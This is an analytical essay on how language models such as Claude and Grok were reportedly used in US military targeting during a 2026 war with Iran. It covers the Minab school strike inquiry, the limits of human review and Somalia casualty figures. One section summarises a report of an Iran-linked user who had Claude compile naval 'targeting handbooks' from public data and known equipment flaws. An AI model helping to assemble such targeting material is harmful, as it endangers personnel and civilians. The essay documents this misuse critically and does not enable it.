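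This is a guess about how the parts fit together, but one of Anthropic's own tests supports the part about coordinates. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how accurately models could locate 6,000 social media photographs without search or other tools. The most accurate was Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic has not released to the general public. Its median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of a similar guessing game, and it placed about 24 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre. That is still far too imprecise to aim a missile. A model in Maven has access to imagery with known positions, so the test doesn't measure how well Maven locates things, but it does make it very unlikely that Claude worked out aim points by itself.

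The Post's sources also said the software suggested the "hundreds of targets" during planning before the war, but later accounts combined this claim with the first day's total. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* does so in its headline, although its text separates the two claims. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. Some of those suggestions may never have reached the final list, and others may have been in American files for years. The reports don't establish how many of the targets struck would have been missed by officers without the software.

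Defense One concludes that Claude is an add-on. Maven's tools for merging data and assessing damage are older than any language model, and Palantir's AI platform offered other models before Claude reached classified networks. The Post's sources described Claude as more important. One said that combining Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". Both accounts could be right, because a staff can come to depend on a convenient tool it could in principle do without.

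Two other possible uses matter for supervision, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists evaluating the legality of attacks among the reported uses of AI in Iran. If a lawyer starts from a model's draft, and that draft is based on the same target record everyone else used, the legal review is less independent. CSIS raises the possibility that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helps write Maven's software, though neither the government nor its suppliers had confirmed this. A fault introduced that way could affect every target file, and a reviewer looking at one file would be unlikely to notice it.

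### Which model Maven runs now

Claude seems to have been the only language model in Maven when the war began. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that adding a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Two of the Post's sources said the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready, despite the president's order to stop. According to CSIS, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably be integrated with other language models too.

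The public learned of one such model through an unrelated lawsuit. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI over the gas turbines at its data centre in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security. In support, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared that the department "currently relies" on a government version of xAI's model, Grok. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), he said it runs in Maven and supports missions that include targeting.

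Stanley also declared that Maven had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* and International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* both give Grok some of the credit in their headlines. Stanley encouraged this reading by praising the efficiency Grok had made possible. But he credited the 2,000 targets to Maven, and he was speaking in June about a model the Pentagon was using "currently". If the 96 hours were the first four days of the war, Grok is very unlikely to have been involved, since Michael said the Pentagon then depended on one AI supplier. eWeek adds that the filing does not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently.

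Stanley's office runs Maven and he made his statement under oath, so it is better evidence than an anonymous remark to a newspaper. But he made it to help persuade a judge that the data centre was indispensable, which gave him a strong reason to stress Grok's importance. The declaration is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June, but it doesn't reliably show how much Grok contributed.

It is harder to establish which other models Maven runs. Stanley called Grok one of four models then capable of supporting national security work. Klare wrote in May that the Pentagon had recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role. The six months that Trump allowed for phasing out Claude ended in late August, but Claude may still be in use.

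Changing models during a war makes reviewers' work harder. When the war started, planners had worked with Claude for about a year, long enough for an attentive analyst to learn which questions it tended to get wrong, but Grok may get different questions wrong.

### What officials have said about supervision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the main official account in a video briefing on 11 March. He said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cooper has also said that humans make the final decisions about what to strike. The White House claimed in April that all 13,000 targets were legitimate. When George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) came out on 5 March, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude. Since then, officials have talked mostly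 about speed. Anthropic cannot describe the human reviews of targets because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models.

These statements are not enough to show whether supervision in this campaign passed the five tests. They come closest on independent information, because a procedure for it exists. According to The New York Times, when data from the Defense Intelligence Agency is old, officers are supposed to update and verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but they sometimes don't in the opening days of a war. Officials have not disclosed how often officers updated and verified targets this way in the Iran campaign.

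They haven't disclosed how much time reviewers had, either. Cooper's "seconds" refers to searching data, not to approving a target. But a reviewer who wants to check a language model's work has to read some of the same material. A simulated intelligence task reported by Anthropic gives an idea of how long this could take. Models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and sort people by how relevant they were to an investigation. The median case had about 37,000 words of material. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce its assessment, whereas a person would need about two and a half hours just to read it all.

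If each of 340 targets a day rested on that much text, reading it all would take 850 hours a day, which is more than 100 analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. The United States has enough intelligence staff to do this, but it would defeat the purpose of the software. Reviewers presumably read a sample or rely on the summary. It would help to know which, and whether anyone has told them what they must open before approving a target.

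Central Command has not published an error rate for Claude or Grok in this work, though it may have internal figures. Any internal figure from early 2026 would be for Claude, so reviewers who now use Grok would need a new one.

Little has been reported about whether officers had the power to refuse a target. In the first week of the war, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a press conference that there were "no stupid rules of engagement", which probably didn't encourage officers to object. But rules of engagement are not approval procedures, and his remark is not evidence that a superior overrode an officer who objected to a target.

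Maven might do best on traceability, because officers can select a target and order the attack in the same program, which could easily record each step. The Pentagon has not published any such records. O'Connor reports that by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry into the school strike.

### What speed gained

The strongest evidence that AI helped in this campaign concerns threat warnings for aircrews rather than target selection. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Brennan cites this in The Washington Institute's analysis as an advantage beyond faster targeting. A crew can die if a warning arrives late, while a false warning usually only causes a detour. A mistaken strike can't be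 undone, so saving the same half-hour before an attack is less useful if people would have spent it checking the target.

Faster targeting can save lives. One of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, and Klare reports that American officials value the speed because it keeps Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. The case for speed is much stronger for launchers and for many of the 1,500 air-defence targets in the White House's count than for the 1,450 industrial targets, most of which could have been struck a day later.

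Accounts differ on how much the tempo achieved overall. Cooper said that American forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days. In July, he reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". By November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

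The war's disappointing results weaken the case for rushing target reviews, because a commander needs a military advantage to justify cutting a review short. They are not evidence that officers reviewed the targets badly. A command that runs out of good targets may be tempted to accept worse ones, which was also a risk with Lavender. There is no public evidence that Central Command did this.

### What the critics know

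Feldstein also said that operators' time to review intelligence on each target is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no number. Noah Sylvia of the think tank RUSI said in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were under greater pressure to create targets quickly, also without giving a number. Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security and the University of Oxford, called human reviews of machine decisions "essentially perfunctory", but Responsible Statecraft took the remark from an earlier interview. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, asked how far people review each target on such long lists before they authorise strikes. A question is closer to what the evidence allows, since none of these critics claims to have watched the staff at work.

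Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software that copies the existing process will produce the same mistakes faster. He sees the biggest risk in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. Without those checks, a command can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that armed forces seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

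A command could adopt Lewis's proposal without slowing down, because the checking happens after the strike. It would also provide the error rates that reviewers lack. But the checking comes too late to protect people in the first building struck, and it works only if someone looks for civilian deaths. Klare writes that Maven can use damage reports to produce new target lists within minutes. If a report lists a mistaken identification as a success, the mistake may therefore also affect the next list.

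Brennan thinks the software proved its worth, and she also wants analysts to know when to question its recommendations. She and the critics disagree mainly about how valuable the speed was.

### Claude on the Iranian side

The fullest public description of the use of a language model to work on targets in this conflict concerns an opponent of the United States. It appears in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic can investigate accounts on its own service, and the report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

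One of the cases was an "Iran-nexus" user who had Claude collect and analyse public data in order to recommend American naval targets in the region. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, quotes the passage at length. Claude helped build a program that gathered open information and tracked the positions of ships. The user compiled the results into what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". They included:

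- names of American personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs
- the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast from their transponders
- scripts for searching commercial satellite imagery
- a list of public websites that gave away the movements of naval ships.

The user also had Claude compile known security flaws in shipboard equipment, such as satellite terminals and industrial controls. Other Iran-linked users used Claude for propaganda and for surveillance of opposition figures and minorities, according to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026).

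Anthropic did not name the user or the ships, and outsiders can't check how it traced the account to Iran. It also selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such use is. The handbooks alone are not enough for a strike, because a missile crew needs a ship's current location, and a warship that has switched off its transponder won't appear in this kind of public data. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any Iranian operation used the material. It is also not known whether anyone checked the recommendations before passing them on.

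Claude mostly provided labour, finding and putting together material, much of it already public. Anthropic argues that the effort this work takes has protected people and facilities from intelligence targeting more than secrecy has. In both the American and Iranian uses, the model brought together information that people had found too slow to combine by hand.

Anthropic banned the account, developed ways to detect similar activity and shared its findings with the authorities. A ban does not always stop a user for long. In a biology case in the same report, the operator of a service that gave virologists access to Claude was back within days of losing its accounts. An Iranian unit could also switch to a different model. In Anthropic's test with photographs, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had a median error of 385 kilometres, compared with 384 for Claude Sonnet 5. If the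 unit ran Kimi on its own computers, no supplier could see what it was doing.

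## The investigation of the Minab school strike

Journalists have traced one American target in Iran through most of the targeting cycle. The target was a building in the southern town of Minab. American records listed it as part of a naval base, but it had been an elementary school for years. At least two missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, has named 157 of the people who died, 123 of them children.

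The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Anyone can use satellite images to check what the building looked like from above, but the public has to rely mostly on anonymous officials for what happened inside the American staff, and those officials emphasise different failures.

### From naval base to school

The base belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from the regular military, and the school building was originally part of it. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building had also disappeared, a sports field had been marked out on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The sports field and bright walls were already visible in 2018, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon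 Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on CNN.

It isn't clear when classes began. Officials briefed on the inquiry told the Times that the building was not always a school, so the military label may have stayed correct for a while after the fence went up, but by 2026 it had been wrong for years. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so discovering the error did not require secret sources.

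The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the target database, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to set the coordinates. If this account is right, the missiles went where the staff had aimed them. The rule that a protected building on a base needs its own entry could not protect the school while the database listed it as military, and a collateral damage estimate would have left out the pupils for the same reason.

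According to the Times, the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. Then President Trump made that navy one of the main targets of the war, and rarely needed files about it became urgent.

### The note of 2019

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the target database. The Decoder, citing press reports from June 2026, says at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies.

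This analyst had the right answer almost seven years before the strike, and so had as good a chance as anyone to prevent it. Before the Belgrade strike, the officer who doubted the target had three days to raise concerns by telephone. The Minab analyst had far more time but no particular reason to hurry, because in 2019 the target list was for a war that might never happen. It isn't known whether the analyst also told anyone, or whether anyone had the job of reading such notes. In the first of the questions he sent to Hegseth on 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about potential targets.

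Staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the record. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Such reviews can do harm because each one makes an old identification look newly confirmed. If the reviewers worked from the database entry, they repeated the kind of shared-source failure that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy.

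Outdated imagery, which news reports usually blame, may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019, a year after the pitch and the painted walls were visible. A newer picture would have helped, but the one in the file may already have shown a school. If it did, the reviewers either did not open it or looked at it for another purpose, such as checking the coordinates. CNN's sources say the intelligence on the school was ten years old. The two reports could both be true if the written identification was older than the picture.

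### Warnings before the war

Senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began, according to CNN's sources. Analysts could not update every file, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed most dangerous to American forces. Many lower-priority files, including the one for Minab, were still outdated when the attack began.

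Reviewing the files in this order made some sense, because a launcher, unlike a naval base, can move within an hour. But the analysts seem to have ranked files by the threat to American troops rather than by the chance that civilians had moved in. Ranking by the chance of civilians would have put old files on fixed buildings in towns among the first to check.

Both databases, MIDB and MARS, displayed warnings that the Iranian files needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. Common Dreams quotes CNN as reporting that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes, and that this directly contributed to the attack on the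 school (Zachary Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

The commanders had the power to refuse, and they had been alerted that the intelligence was old, but not that one of the buildings was a school. A commander who sees the same warning on hundreds of files learns very little about any one of them. This makes bypassing the warning easier to understand, but does not justify it.

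Nobody has disclosed how many of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets carried a warning, so the time needed to heed the warnings can only be estimated. If 500 targets carried one and comparing an old image with a new one took 20 minutes, the work would have taken 167 hours, or about two hours each for 80 analysts. If each file also needed phone calls and a corrected entry, and took half a working day in all, the same 80 analysts would have needed just over three days. According to the Times, the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands.

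Twenty-five U.S. senators pointed out in a letter of 13 July 2026 that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But according to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that the order for an extensive opening assault came in the last days of February. The staff may have had weeks to work on Iran in general but only days to finish a target list long enough for that assault. Even so, the United States chose the starting date, and it could have struck the naval base next to the school a week later.

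Vetting by outside intelligence agencies was one of two further checks that might have caught the mistake. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested this optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Vetting would have helped only if the agencies had looked at something other than the DIA's record.

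The last human review, a day or two before the strike, was the other chance to catch the error. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would have asked for a computer-vision program to compare satellite images for changes, but they didn't know whether anyone had. A reviewer with an old image and a file labeled "naval facility" would have seen no anomaly, and so would have had no reason to request the comparison that would have revealed one. If the military lawyers who reviewed the target list had known about the school, it would have been removed.

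### The attack and its victims

The attack on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to American officials cited by Amnesty International. The provincial governor said that the first missile hit the school an hour later. Witnesses whose accounts Airwars collected gave a later time. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, was in the schoolyard with her preschool class at around 11.16 when a missile struck the steps. Another hit the building less than a minute later. The witnesses' time seems more likely, because parents remember calls from the school at about 11, and the first posts on social media appeared shortly after 11.30.

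By then the staff knew the war had started and were sending the children home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, a teacher and the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and called their parents. The second missile hit that area, and few of those sheltering there survived. Iran's education ministry counted three missiles, and Airwars records at least two.

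If the witnesses are right, about 90 minutes passed between the first strikes on Iran and the one on the school. No one has reported that any American was watching the site during that time. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, so there was no pilot on board who could have seen a playground and turned away. A ship's crew that launches a Tomahawk has to rely on coordinates supplied by other people.

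Iranian reports initially put the death toll at 168, and Iranian officials later said it was at least 175. On 9 April Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, lowered the total to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. By October Airwars, which looks for independent confirmation of names that a government supplies, had counted at least 157 dead. That minimum excludes a driver whom Airwars knows only by occupation and may already have listed by name. At least 95 people were wounded.

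The two counts are close, so the true number is probably within a few of 157. Higher figures persist. In July CNN still attributed to Iranian state media a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, probably because someone had mistaken the old total for the number of children. The early confusion is understandable, since about 40 per cent of the bodies were unrecognisable at first and investigators had to use DNA to identify many of them. The prosecutor's list of 120 pupils includes 73 boys, who had their classrooms on the ground floor, though reports often call the school a girls' school.

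### Humans, databases or Maven

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs caused the error, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Washington Post's sources thought the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources went further and said that humans, not AI, were responsible. The main explanation became the unlinked databases in June and the bypassed warnings in July. In September, Bloomberg also cited staff cuts and overreliance on Maven.

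These explanations are mostly compatible. The unlinked databases explain why the building was still on the list, and the hurry explains why nobody removed it in February. Overreliance on Maven would explain why some staff saw no need to check. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond the article, which lists AI as one of several causes and cites officials involved in an unreleased review.

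According to the Bloomberg account, Central Command used Maven to build and check lists in minutes, work that had previously taken hours. Some of its staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag Minab. This is the most direct evidence from the Iran war of automation bias in a targeting staff. In the experiments' terms, it would be an omission error. But the story doesn't give the number of staff who expected this, or establish that any of them handled the Minab file.

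If the databases displayed warnings, that is also hard to reconcile with CNN's story that staff were waiting for a warning from Maven. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but not on Maven's map, so that commanders knew the files were old while officers working on the map saw nothing wrong. Or everyone may have seen the warnings, and some people later preferred to blame the software. The inquiry could settle this by checking what each officer's screen displayed.

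Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair description of who maintains the data, and nothing published suggests that Maven malfunctioned. But a program can work as designed while its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. If that happens, someone has failed to train them or to show the program's limits on the screen. Whether Palantir or the Pentagon was responsible for doing so depends on contracts and training materials that neither has released.

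Palantir's later additions to Maven show that such a check was technically possible. Erfan treats them as a sign that Palantir had left a gap, but they are poor evidence of fault. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies won't be afraid to make them.

### Whether software chose the school

No public source says that Maven recommended the school or the base. The site had been in American files for years, and analysts had reviewed it repeatedly. Albergotti reports that the military currently uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab site was a deliberate target at a fixed address. It is therefore very unlikely that Maven first identified the building as military.

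Whether Maven helped move an old entry onto the target list for 28 February is less clear. If the software suggested targets during the planning, as the Post's sources said, a search for Guard Corps naval sites would have returned Minab. The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select targets, but an officer could still have accepted its suggestion. In that case, the software would have influenced the timing and perhaps the priority of a strike based on a human mistake.

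There is no evidence that a language model played any part in this strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role. The belief that it did probably comes from reports, including The Decoder's, that credited Claude with about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officers did use Claude to summarise documents, so it could have summarised this folder. If the folder described a naval facility and did not mention a school, an accurate summary would have repeated the error.

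Albergotti argues the opposite, that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have exposed it. This is plausible if the system has current images and web access, and someone has told it to look for signs of civilian use. Central Command's staff had both sources available and didn't consult them. The mistake went undetected in February because nobody had required people or software to make the check.

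### A team of ten reduced to one

After a 2022 law created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon added staff to reduce civilian deaths, both at the centre and in the commands, including Central Command. Under Hegseth it dismantled most of these units. According to the Bloomberg investigation, it cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

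A former Pentagon official quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* said that the attack followed naturally from these cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality over legality. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues more cautiously that reliance on outdated information would suggest a breakdown. It says that American forces have improved their procedures in recent years, for example by using several intelligence sources and teams that advise on the civilian surroundings.

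With 1,000 targets to review over 30 eight-hour days, ten people would have 2.4 hours for each and one person would have about 14 minutes. Fourteen minutes is enough to find a building on a public map, but one person can't keep that up for a month with no other duties, and would have needed to see the target list to catch the error. Such a team is valuable less for its hours than because its members start with who lives and works around a site. They are therefore more likely than a targeting officer to consult public maps and recent photographs, and less likely to rely on the database entry.

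Still, the wrong entry also went uncorrected in the years before the cuts, when the team was larger. The team may never have had a reason to examine an Iranian naval base in peacetime, but that doesn't explain why nobody asked it to in February. The cuts seem to have removed one of the few reviewers likely to use independent information, though we can't tell whether that reviewer would have got to Minab in time.

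Targeting specialists were also in short supply. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Changes to Maven and their limits

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more public information about civilian activity near targets. It has also tightened its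 procedures for updating the files of planned targets before authorising a strike.

The anomaly flags could be a real improvement on the old warnings. An alert that a playground has appeared beside the aim point gives a commander a specific reason to refuse the strike, and ignoring it would be very hard to defend in an inquiry. A warning that a file is ten years old applies to half the list, so it gives the commander nothing specific to weigh. Public information also helps, because it doesn't come from the target database.

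But Maven cannot correct that database. If it flags a target as a school and an officer drops the target, the wrong entry stays in the database until a person changes it, and another staff using a different system could later rely on it. Maven also cannot remove a target, and Pentagon officials stress that human commanders still decide on strikes. By CNN's account, human commanders failed in February despite having warnings in front of them. Changing the software would not give commanders more time or hold them accountable for bypassing an alert.

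The upgrade is meant to make relying on Maven safer, but it may also give staff more reason to stop checking for stale files themselves. Those who wrongly expected Maven to flag such files would now be right to expect it. Relying on the new flags would be acceptable if they caught nearly every error, but Central Command has published no figures on how many known errors they catch or how often they raise false alarms. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to a deadly mistake.

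### The legal assessments

Most lawyers who have written about the strike start from the duty to verify targets in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. The legal analyst Joseph Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, treated the case as a failure from which the armed forces must learn. His main argument, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), is that approving the strike without current, verified intelligence was a violation in its own right, because the attacker could see the site freely, the installation was fixed and the evidence of civilian use was available. On this view it doesn't matter that nobody meant to hit a school. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to go ahead on such old intelligence "inexcusable".

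A state can breach the law through carelessness, but a court convicts a person of a war crime only if that person had a guilty state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, the crime is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, meaning that the attacker knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. An officer who honestly believed the building was a barracks would have a strong defence under either standard. Under the recklessness standard, the guilt of a commander who bypassed warnings could depend on whether he knew only that many files were old or also that some of the sites in them might now be full of civilians.

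In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council had created to investigate abuses by Iran, published an analysis of two American air strikes from 28 February, including the one on the school. It concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), Gabor Rona thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) was more critical, calling the analysis unconvincing in its title. The reported evidence about what commanders knew comes from anonymous sources, so any finding on their state of mind is likely to remain weaker than the finding that the building was a school.

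Two law professors treated the questions separately in November on the website Just Security. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the available evidence establishes a violation of the law of war. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published a day later, discusses how the United States might be held accountable. Separating the questions is useful because a state can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no prosecutor could convict any individual officer. Human Rights Watch asks for compensation for the victims and prosecutions "where appropriate".

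### What the Pentagon has not released

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. According to Cohen, analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days that the cause was "obviously old info". Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation that month, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported, and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command.

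The general submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the witnesses' accounts to avoid repeating the mistake. No one ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They linked it to the previous year, when a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success and Hegseth later dismissed the DIA's director.

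Another American official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the agencies that would normally carry out that stage might have contributed to the error. The official attributed the delay since April to having to trace failures that went back years. Both points are reasonable, since the DIA maintained the faulty record, but they don't explain why the Pentagon could not publish an unclassified summary in the meantime.

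Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) noted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement on the strike four and a half months later. Admiral Cooper had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The senators asked for the complete report by 20 July, and Kaine asked for answers by 14 August. Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, and O'Connor reported in late November that it was still unpublished.

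Without it, outsiders can't tell who approved the target, whether that person saw a warning about this file, or whether anyone requested vetting. They also can't tell how Maven presented the site, or who, if anyone, read the 2019 note. The inquiry may not establish how many other targets on the list had files as old as this one. CNN's sources said there were many. People noticed the mistake at Minab because it killed more than a hundred children in a building that could be identified by parents, by reporters and in satellite images. A similar error at an empty warehouse, or at a house with one family in it, might never come to light.

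## Strike counts and civilian deaths before and after AI

Counting civilian deaths across many strikes might show how often reviewers miss mistakes, which a single strike can't. If software sped up targeting so much that reviewers caught fewer errors, civilians should have died in a larger share of strikes after militaries began using it. But that share also depends on the rules for attacking, the kind of target and how well deaths are recorded.

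### Two years on either side of Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) makes this comparison for Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. According to Katrina Manson's book, in December 2017 Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts for the two years before and the two years after. The table's third row and last column are calculated from these counts.

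| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The higher average accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

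Only those 19 could reflect worse review, and the evidence for a real change is thin. About nine of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period, and about 31 of 153 did in the second. If the risk that a strike would harm civilians had stayed the same, chance alone would produce at least as large a difference in rates more than a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent would take around 600 strikes in each period. The harmful strikes did not become deadlier, killing an average of between two and three civilians each in both periods.

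But dividing deaths by the number of strikes may understate the software's role in them. Shabibi points out that a programme meant to find additional targets and attack them sooner would be expected to increase the number of strikes. If Maven caused some of the additional strikes, it contributed to the deaths in them, however carefully officers reviewed each one. Deaths per strike is the better measure of review, but total deaths matter more for judging the technology's effect on Somalis.

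### The rules changed first

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The directive is secret, but Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) cites reports that it weakened the protection of civilians. Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, it had also needed to show that a person threatened the United States, but after the directive, membership of the armed group al-Shabaab was enough. Fewer other agencies then had to vet a strike. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used private contractors more.

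Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without software. Several also removed or weakened human checks, so the Somali figures may well reflect weaker supervision. But a president relaxed that supervision by directive, which did not require software.

The looser rules also complicate the comparison, because they already applied for the last nine months of the "before" period. Amnesty International found that reported strikes increased dramatically after the directive, so part of the rise began before Maven. Comparing only those nine months with the two years that followed would be fairer, since the looser rules applied throughout. But the nine months contain fewer than 64 strikes, so chance would affect the result even more.

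When the military began to rely on Maven in Somalia is also unclear. Operators there at first found the algorithms useless and disconnected them. Bot Mutiny quotes Shabibi's own conclusion that, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, establishing its role in a large sample is "nigh impossible". Suppose, for example, that Maven helped with 30 of the 153 strikes and doubled the share of those that harmed civilians from 14 to 28 per cent. The share for all 153 would rise only to about 17 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

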